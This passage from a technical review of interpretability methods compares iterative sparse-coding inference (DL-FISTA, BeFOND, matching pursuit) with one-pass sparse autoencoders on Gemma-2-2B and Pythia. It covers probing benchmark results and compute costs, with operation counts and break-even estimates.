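The number of active atoms is another possible cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues control DL-FISTA's sparsity with a penalty of 0.1, while a TopK autoencoder uses a fixed number of atoms. The two would have the same L0 only if someone had tuned one to match the other, and their description of the setup doesn't mention this. The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. In a lasso solution, an atom can stay out of the code only if its inner product with the residual is at most the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 can keep out many atoms if the activation has length 1, but if the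 length is 100, the penalty is a thousandth of it, and the code could use nearly as many atoms as the activation has entries. Such a code would hardly be sparse, but it would reconstruct the activation very well and do well in a whole-code probe.

The Pythia autoencoder also had little training, only 50,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million, and many of their benchmark scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million. Neither method is likely to have learned a good dictionary from 50,000 tokens, yet both matched the raw probe. This fits the calculation that a whole-code probe doesn't require good atoms. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that small models may represent the labelled concepts less robustly, so they focus on Gemma-2-2B rather than Pythia-160M, which is itself larger than Pythia-70M.

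The order of the three methods matches only the synthetic tests with small dictionaries, though Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that it is the order their synthetic tests predict. DL-FISTA fell behind a linear probe in the synthetic tests with thousands of features, so it would be expected to lose to the raw probe on Gemma, where the dictionary has 16,384 atoms. It may have done better on Gemma because it had more or easier training data, or because whole-code probes don't require a correct dictionary.

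The benchmark also doesn't test new combinations of familiar features, where iterative inference should help most, because its training and test texts come from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, and they leave building one to future work.

SAEBench already has some of what such a test would need, because its test for spurious correlations uses labels for both profession and gender. An experimenter could train an encoder and a classifier on biographies of male surgeons and of women in other professions, and then test both on female surgeons. The dictionary would have to be learned from texts that include all of these features, so that only the combination was new to the encoder. Even then, the language model's training data would have included female surgeons, and training may have arranged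 the model's directions so that this combination is easy to detect.

### BeFOND with one feature per concept

Vafaii and colleagues ran the stricter test, which limits classifiers to one or five features, on 113 tasks. They used the same setup as in their RAVEL experiments, with 10 inference steps for BeFOND at test time. The table shows results for the largest dictionaries, which have 524,288 features.

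| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 50 million | 0.774 |
| Gemma Scope autoencoder | 8 billion | 0.774 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 |

BeFOND leads the best one-pass model by 1.5 percentage points, much more than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each model). The gain is still modest, equivalent to about 7% fewer errors.

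BeFOND's lead grows with the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 features, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while the Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders each gained only about 0.006. At the smallest size, BeFOND was only about 0.3 percentage points ahead of the Matryoshka autoencoder. A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, which BeFOND's learning rule is designed to find, so the growing lead may reflect better dictionary learning more than better inference.

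Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope autoencoder after about 6 million training tokens, more than 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But the Matryoshka autoencoder also matched it, with 160 times fewer tokens than Gemma Scope. One-feature accuracy seems to need little training data, so the comparison with Gemma Scope exaggerates how unusual BeFOND's efficiency is.

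The methods' accuracies were closer together when the probe used five features. Their order on two other measures, the F1 score and how well the probe ranks positive texts above negative ones, changed with dictionary size. If a one-pass autoencoder spreads a concept over several features, a classifier using five of them recovers much of what a single feature misses. BeFOND's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from gathering more of a concept into one feature rather than from encoding much more information overall.

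The choice of L0 may have put the one-pass models at a disadvantage on probing. Vafaii and colleagues chose it by RAVEL score. This favored those models on RAVEL, but not necessarily on probing. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores tend to be highest with an L0 above 400, while probing sometimes works best at moderate values. Probing scores varied little with L0 in their tests, so the effect may be small, but BeFOND's lead is also small.

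Differences in scale could also affect accuracy. BeFOND outputs a probability between 0 and 1 for each feature, whereas a one-pass encoder's weights can vary widely in size. If features are chosen by mean difference, as in SAEBench, a one-pass model is more likely to lose accuracy because this rule ranks a large but noisy feature above a smaller, cleaner one.

The mean-field model, which also infers each code iteratively, scored 2.3 points below the Matryoshka autoencoder. As on RAVEL, iteration alone was not enough.

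### Better reconstruction, worse probing

Matching pursuit is the clearest case in which iterative inference came with lower probe scores. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. All had about 32,000 atoms and were trained on the same 300 million tokens. He compared models with the same L0, about 85 or about 265, so differences in sparsity can't explain the results.

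The matching pursuit models explained more of the variance in the activations than the one-pass models at both levels of L0. But all of them scored worse on the probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, by what Chanin calls a notable margin, whether the probes used one feature or 16. They also did much worse on SAEBench's measure of absorption, although they were designed to handle hierarchical features.

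Chanin suggests that the more flexible encoder improves reconstruction in ways that don't correspond to the model's features, such as absorption. Absorption could lower a probe score. In the earlier example, a solver represents "short" with the merged atom alone and leaves the "starts with S" atom at zero. Plain projection gives the "starts with S" atom a score of 1, as it does for other words that start with S. A one-feature probe for "starts with S" therefore does better with plain projection, even though the solver's code is sparser and reconstructs the activation perfectly.

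Explaining away can raise a one-feature score by removing false activations caused by overlap, but it can also lower the score by turning off a general feature when a more specific atom accounts for the same evidence. Allowing the classifier more features should reduce this loss, since it can also use the specific atoms. The matching pursuit models still did worse with 16 features, so either the concepts were spread over many specific atoms or absorption wasn't the only problem.

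Chanin trained only three matching pursuit models and says the work is not a rigorous analysis. One of the three always ran 85 steps instead of stopping when the residual was small enough. It reconstructed slightly better than the adaptive version but also scored below the one-pass models on probing, so the stopping rule doesn't explain the low scores. Each model learned its own dictionary, and matching pursuit influenced the atoms throughout training, so the low scores could come from the atoms, the greedy choice of atoms for each activation, or both.

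One-pass autoencoders show the same mismatch between reconstruction and probing. Among the dictionaries of about 65,000 features that Karvonen and colleagues trained, ReLU autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions worst, yet those with an L0 above 200 had the best one-feature probing scores. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best at the more usual L0 of 40 to 200, although they reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders did. Lowering reconstruction error, by iteration or otherwise, therefore doesn't necessarily improve concept detection.

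### Probing with a fixed dictionary

All the comparisons so far changed both the dictionary and the inference method. Sun and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and refined the encoder's codes with ISTA. According to a summary by Vafaii and colleagues, further refining a BatchTopK autoencoder's codes improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probe scores.

There are at least three possible reasons. The encoder may already detect the labelled concepts well because they are common and strongly represented. Averaging over tokens may remove much of the noise that refinement would otherwise correct. And refinement may mostly adjust weak features, as DeepMind's comparison of gradient pursuit and encoders suggests.

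Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce dependence on a single shared encoder without using a solver. Their LocA-SAE groups features with similar directions and uses grouped encoders that still run in one pass. On Gemma, it had no dead features but scored below a standard autoencoder on the same probes, so using more of the dictionary did not make the code better at predicting labels.

The early peak in BeFOND's probing scores, described in the previous section, also suggests that most of the benefit for concept detection comes from the first few steps. Later steps may even remove activity that a probe could use.

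Refinement did help on a different kind of probing test. In targeted probe perturbation, an experimenter trains a classifier for each of several classes, sets the features most relevant to one class to zero, and checks whether accuracy falls only for that class. Vafaii and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues' refined and fully solved codes were more selective in this test on Pythia-160M, and that these codes generally worked better for influencing the model's text by changing features.

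Detecting a concept may be easier than removing it. A probe can detect a concept from one feature that usually occurs with it, but removing the concept cleanly requires a code that assigns the right amount of the activation to each relevant feature. If an encoder gives "December" part of the weight that belongs to "Christmas", a cutoff on "Christmas" may still detect the concept, but setting "Christmas" to zero leaves some of the concept behind. A solver can correct the weights without changing the probe's accuracy.

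The table lists the probing results that involve iterative inference. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy relative to the best one-pass autoencoder in the same comparison.

| Result | Test | Effect on score | Dictionary held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, DL-FISTA on Pythia-70M | Whole code | +0.17 | No |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, DL-FISTA on Gemma-2-2B | Whole code | +1.16 | No |
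| Vafaii and colleagues, BeFOND | One feature | +1.5 | No |
| Vafaii and colleagues, mean-field with Adam | One feature | −2.3 | No |
| Chanin, matching pursuit | 1 and 16 features | Lower | No |
| Sun and colleagues, ISTA refinement | Probes on BatchTopK codes | Little change | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, refined and solved codes | Targeted probe perturbation | Higher | Yes |
| Vafaii and colleagues, 1 to 40 BeFOND steps | Sparse probing | Peak within the first few steps | Yes |

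Only the three results with a fixed dictionary isolate the effect of inference. Two of them, from Sun and colleagues, compare a solver directly with a trained encoder, and the third compares short and long runs of the same solver. All the larger differences in accuracy, in both directions, come from systems that also learned different atoms.

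## What iterative inference costs in compute

With 200 iterations, FISTA does about 400 times as much arithmetic per activation as a one-pass encoder, regardless of dictionary size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this setting on Gemma-2-2B, where DL-FISTA's probing accuracy was about one percentage point higher than an autoencoder's. BeFOND's 10 steps require only about as much arithmetic as 20 encoder passes, and a greedy solver with enough memory can require little more than one pass.

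### Counting operations per activation

Multiplying a vector by a matrix with *d* rows and *m* columns takes about *dm* multiplications and as many additions, or 2*dm* operations. A one-pass encoder does this once, and its bias and threshold add a few operations per atom. A FISTA iteration does it twice, first to rebuild the activation from the current code and then to score every atom against the residual, so it takes about 4*dm* operations. *T* iterations therefore take about 2*T* times as many operations as one encoder pass.

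For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, the counts are

$$2dm \approx 75\ \text{million}, \qquad 200 \times 4dm \approx 30\ \text{billion}$$

The language model has about 2.6 billion parameters and needs about 5.2 billion operations per token, roughly two for each parameter. The encoder adds 1.5% to that, while the solver needs nearly six times as many operations as the model. Someone who only wants the activations at layer 12 can stop the model halfway, after about 2 billion operations, and the solver then needs about 15 times as many operations as it takes to produce the activation.

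A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would take less than a second to encode a million tokens, about 50 seconds to run Gemma on them and five minutes to solve for their codes. The solver is fast enough for a small study. The eight probing sets contain 40,000 texts, and at 128 tokens each the solver would take about 26 minutes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that run time wasn't a limitation in their experiments on real data. By the same calculation, the solver would take four weeks on 8 billion tokens, the number Google DeepMind used to train its larger Gemma Scope autoencoders.

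### When stored products help

Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest computing the Gram matrix *D*ᵀ*D* once and reusing it. Each iteration then needs a single product with an *m* × *m* matrix, which takes 2*m*² operations instead of 4*dm*. This reduces the operation count only when the dictionary has fewer than twice as many atoms as dimensions, and language model dictionaries are usually much larger. The memory figures below assume 32-bit numbers.

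| | Pythia-70M, 2,048 atoms | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 atoms | Gemma-2-2B, 524,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per iteration, dictionary only | 4.2 million | 151 million | 4.8 billion |
| Operations per iteration, stored products | 8.4 million | 537 million | 550 billion |
| Memory for the dictionary | 4 MB | 151 MB | 4.8 GB |
| Memory for the products | 17 MB | 1.1 GB | 1.1 TB |

Storing the products would raise the number of operations in 200 iterations from 30 billion to 107 billion for the Gemma dictionary with 16,384 atoms. For the largest dictionary, the products would nearly fill the memory of eight NVIDIA H200s, which are among the larger data-centre GPUs.

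Stored products become useful if the solver skips the zeros in the code. With 100 non-zero weights, it needs only 100 columns of the Gram matrix, and an iteration takes about 3 million operations instead of 151 million. Running time will probably fall by less, because moving the numbers can take longer than multiplying them. Each activation needs its own 100 columns, so for a batch of 4,096 activations the solver would read about 27 GB at every iteration, whereas the dense version reads the same 151 MB dictionary for the whole batch.

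### Greedy solvers

Matching pursuit rescores every atom at each step, so without stored products each step takes as much compute as one encoder pass, and the total grows in proportion to L0. With 50 active atoms on Gemma, the total is 3.8 billion operations.

If the solver stores the inner products between atoms in a Gram matrix, it can update every score after picking an atom by subtracting a multiple of one column, which takes only 2*m* operations. Fifty steps then add 1.6 million operations to the 75 million for the first scoring. Orthogonal matching pursuit changes all the chosen weights at each step, which brings its total to about 117 million.

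| Method on Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 atoms | Operations per activation | Encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 75 million | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, stored products | 77 million | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 50 steps, stored products | 117 million | 1.6 |
| BeFOND, 10 steps | 1.5 billion | 20 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, dictionary only | 3.8 billion | 50 |
| FISTA, 200 iterations, dictionary only | 30 billion | 400 |

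Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that a matching pursuit step takes order *m* operations and a FISTA step takes order *m*². Both figures assume that the inner products between atoms are already stored, and the matching pursuit figure leaves out the initial scoring, which makes up nearly all of the computation here. They note that matching pursuit uses a GPU poorly because each choice of atom depends on the previous one. Its low operation count therefore doesn't guarantee a short run time.

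### The compute comparison of O'Neill and colleagues

O'Neill and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about compute. In their synthetic test with an unknown dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes best, and they write that it used compute comparable to that of a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units.

Their formula for inference-time optimisation agrees with the count above. It charges about four operations per entry of the dictionary for each iteration, and multiplies this by the number of iterations and the number of activations. Their formula for sparse coding inference does neither:

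$$2MN + N n_s$$

Here *M* is the number of dimensions, *N* the number of atoms and *n*ₛ the number of activations. The matrix term appears once, regardless of the number of activations or steps per activation. The table applies their formulas to the 1,024 test activations in that experiment, where *M* = 8 and *N* = 16. The last row assumes 1,000 steps, the number they used on test data in a related experiment.

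| Formula | Operations for 1,024 activations |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 17,000 |
| One-pass encoder with decoder | 541,000 |
| Multilayer encoder with decoder, 256 hidden units | 13 million |
| Inference-time optimisation, 1,000 steps | 721 million |

The first formula gives sparse coding 1/32 of the compute of a single encoder pass with decoding. This can't be right, because even one step of sparse coding has to score every atom for every activation. The last formula describes essentially the same kind of computation, but gives about 1,300 times the compute of the one-pass autoencoder, or 55 times that of the multilayer one.

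During training, however, O'Neill and colleagues keep a code for every activation and update the codes and the dictionary together, so they don't solve for the codes from scratch each time the dictionary changes. At this size, a training step takes roughly 1,000 operations per activation for sparse coding and about 39,000 for the multilayer encoder. Their claim could therefore hold for training, and might even understate sparse coding's advantage. But this advantage comes from the small dictionary, which has 128 entries, far fewer than the hidden layer has weights.

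Their formulas can't settle the question, because the ones for training the encoders also leave out a factor. These formulas multiply the number of operations for one activation by the number of passes through the training set, but not by the number of activations in it. In the larger test with 1,000 features, this gives about 3 × 10⁸ operations for the widest encoder's whole training run. O'Neill and colleagues report that the multilayer encoders overtook the linear one at about 3 × 10¹⁴, so their plots must use a different count. Even if training compute were comparable, compute on new activations would not be, because iterative inference needs a separate optimisation for each one.

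### Measured training times

On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that DL-FISTA with 200 iterations took about as long as the autoencoders for up to 1,000 features. With more features, its run time rose to as much as 6,000 seconds. If their program stored the products between atoms, as they recommend, that would explain part of the rise, because with 10,000 features in 139 dimensions, an iteration with stored products takes 36 times as many operations as one without them.

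Vafaii and colleagues timed BeFOND and three other methods on eight H200 GPUs, using about the first million tokens of each training run. They timed each model once and excluded data loading and code compilation.

| Atoms | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33 s | 2.7 s | 3.0 s | 2.7 s |
| 65,536 | 119 s | 9.2 s | 10.7 s | 10.2 s |
| 131,072 | 235 s | 17.9 s | 20.1 s | 19.9 s |
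| 524,288 | 989 s | 70.1 s | 77.4 s | 78.3 s |

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK. BeFOND's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, as expected for a solver that works with the dictionary directly without forming the Gram matrix. At these speeds, the full run of 50 million tokens with the largest dictionary would take nearly 14 hours with BeFOND and about one hour with BatchTopK.

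Inference probably accounts for less than half of BeFOND's training time. One training step of an autoencoder takes about as much compute per activation as six encoder passes, two for running the encoder and decoder and about four for the gradients. BeFOND averages 16 inference steps in training, or 32 passes, which alone would make it about five times slower than the autoencoder. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from updating its dictionary, which requires solving a large system of linear equations, and from fitting its prior separately.

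BeFOND doesn't propagate gradients back through the inference steps, so it avoids storing them, which training with a solver commonly requires. With 524,288 atoms and a batch of 4,096, storing one number per atom for each example would take 8.6 GB per step, or nearly 140 GB for 16 steps.

The mean-field model runs 20 inference steps and still trains about as fast as BatchTopK, but it runs in JAX, while the other models run in PyTorch. With the largest dictionary, 20 dense steps in 78 seconds would require about 150 trillion operations per second on each GPU. NVIDIA rates the H200 at 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the mean-field program probably used a faster, less precise mode. If so, the table doesn't isolate the time added by iterating, and precision and software may affect training time as much as the number of steps does.

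A dictionary for matching pursuit can be slow or fast to train, depending on how it is learned. Chanin found matching pursuit autoencoders slow to train on Gemma. With 85 active atoms, the forward pass alone takes as much compute as about 85 encoder passes, compared with 6 for an entire training step of an ordinary autoencoder. ITDA also uses matching pursuit, but Leask and colleagues report that it needs only about 1% of an autoencoder's training time, because it stores activations as atoms, which avoids gradient descent and takes far fewer tokens. Only building the dictionary is faster, because every new activation still needs matching pursuit.

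### Starting from the encoder's code

Starting from the encoder's output instead of from zero can reduce the number of iterations. By Beck and Teboulle's bound, the number of FISTA iterations needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the distance between the starting code and the solution, so a start ten times closer needs about a tenth of the iterations. The extra encoder pass takes only as much compute as half an iteration.

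Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a warm start helped little. Within the first 10 iterations, it gave a modest advantage with TopK autoencoders and almost none with ReLU or JumpReLU ones. After 100 iterations, it made no difference for any of them. The pattern was the same for dictionaries of other sizes.

This is probably because the encoders' codes were far from the solution. The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders switched on far too many atoms, so FISTA had to remove most of them before it could benefit from the rest. TopK's codes had about the right number of atoms. A warm start should work better with an accurate encoder, but the solver would then have less to correct.

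### Taking fewer steps

The number of steps needed depends on what the code is for. Vafaii and colleagues ran BeFOND for 200 steps in their main synthetic tests but only 10 on Gemma. With 10 steps, inference on the dictionary of 16,384 atoms takes 1.5 billion operations per token, about 30% of the language model's forward pass. Since probing scores peaked early, someone who only wants to detect concepts could stop after three steps, which takes 6 encoder passes of compute. Running 40 steps brings further gains on RAVEL but takes 80 passes.

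Similarly, when Sun and colleagues refined a BatchTopK autoencoder with ISTA, five steps reduced absorption about as much as 50 did. Five steps bring the total to 11 encoder passes.

BeFOND might need fewer steps with a better update. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add momentum, as in FISTA, but momentum takes time to build up, so it may help little over 10 steps.

### Learned steps and larger encoders

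Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that LISTA needs 10 to 20 learned steps to match 100 or more steps of FISTA. But each step of the original LISTA multiplies the code by an *m* × *m* matrix. With *m* = 16,384 atoms, 10 steps, each with its own weights, would take about 6 billion operations, as many as 40 FISTA iterations. The network would also have about 3 billion parameters, more than Gemma-2-2B.

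A design that needs less compute replaces the large matrix with two smaller ones that pass through the activation's 2,304 dimensions, as FISTA does when it rebuilds the activation. Each step then takes 4*dm* operations again, and 10 steps take 1.5 billion. Such a network could learn better steps than ISTA takes, but it would share the encoder's weakness on inputs unlike its training data.

A multilayer encoder with *d* inputs, *H* hidden units and *m* outputs takes 2*H*(*d* + *m*) operations, so its compute depends mostly on the width of the hidden layer. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues used 8,448 hidden units for 16,896 atoms, which takes about 300 million operations, or as much compute as 11.5 passes through an ordinary linear encoder. Their iterative model took 100 steps per batch, equivalent to 200 passes, and its features got lower interpretability scores. With 768 hidden units, matching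 the dimension of the activation, the multilayer encoder would take 5% more operations than a linear one.

Widening the encoder therefore takes less compute than any other way of improving codes on familiar inputs. It doesn't help with new combinations of features, as the earlier example with three features showed.

### Solving for fewer activations or fewer atoms

Many uses don't require a code for every token. Vafaii and colleagues probed just the last token of each text, so their solver had to run only once per text. Averaging over 128 tokens, as in the standard SAEBench procedure, would have needed up to 128 times as many runs.

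When every token matters, the encoder can process all of them and pass only the doubtful ones to an iterative solver. If 1% of tokens go to a 200-iteration solver, the average compute per token is 5 encoder passes instead of 400. Choosing the right 1% is difficult. Reconstruction error is easy to compute, because rebuilding an activation from 50 atoms takes only about 230,000 operations. But selecting tokens this way would miss cases where the encoder reconstructs an activation well with the wrong atoms.

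The solver could also work with fewer atoms. If FISTA uses only the encoder's 500 highest-scoring atoms, 200 iterations on Gemma take 0.9 billion operations instead of 30 billion. The encoder may leave out an atom that another one partly cancels, as happened to atom 2 in the three-atom example, but scoring the whole dictionary once more can catch this. If an atom outside the 500 has an inner product with the residual larger than the lasso penalty, the solver must add it and continue. If none does, the solution is the same as for the full dictionary. Including the first scoring and one final check, the total compute is about 14 encoder passes, though activations that fail the check will need more.

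### Whether fewer training tokens can pay for the solver

BeFOND trained on 50 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope autoencoder with 524,288 atoms trained on 8 billion. Training on fewer tokens could in principle offset BeFOND's slower inference, up to some volume of use. The following estimate measures all compute in encoder passes and treats BeFOND's measured 14-fold slowdown as if it were extra arithmetic.

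| | Gemma Scope | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 50 million |
| Encoder passes per training token | 6 | 84 |
| Total for training | 48 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Encoder passes per token in use | 1 | 20 |

BeFOND saves about 44 billion passes in training and spends 19 more on every token in use. The balance turns after

$$\frac{44 \times 10^9}{19} \approx 2.3\ \text{billion tokens}$$

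If each token instead took 200 FISTA iterations, the break-even point would be about 110 million tokens. The test set that O'Neill and colleagues used to examine features on GPT-2 had 13 million tokens, so research of that kind stays well below both break-even points. A monitor on a service that handles a billion tokens a day would pass the higher one within three days.

The estimate should also include running Gemma to produce the training activations. Vafaii and colleagues computed the statistics for rescaling BeFOND's inputs from 500 million tokens, so Gemma processes 16 times fewer tokens, not 160 times fewer. Including this saving moves the limit to about 2.6 billion tokens.

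The one-pass autoencoders that Vafaii and colleagues trained on the same 50 million tokens also came close to Gemma Scope, so most of the saving in training tokens doesn't come from iterative inference. The BatchTopK model nearly matched Gemma Scope on probing and RAVEL, although using more active atoms per token (a target of 800, compared with Gemma Scope's average of 227) may have helped it on RAVEL.

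BeFOND takes 14 times as much compute to train as that BatchTopK model and about 20 times as much to run, so it uses more compute in total at any volume of use. Only its higher RAVEL and probing scores can justify the extra compute.
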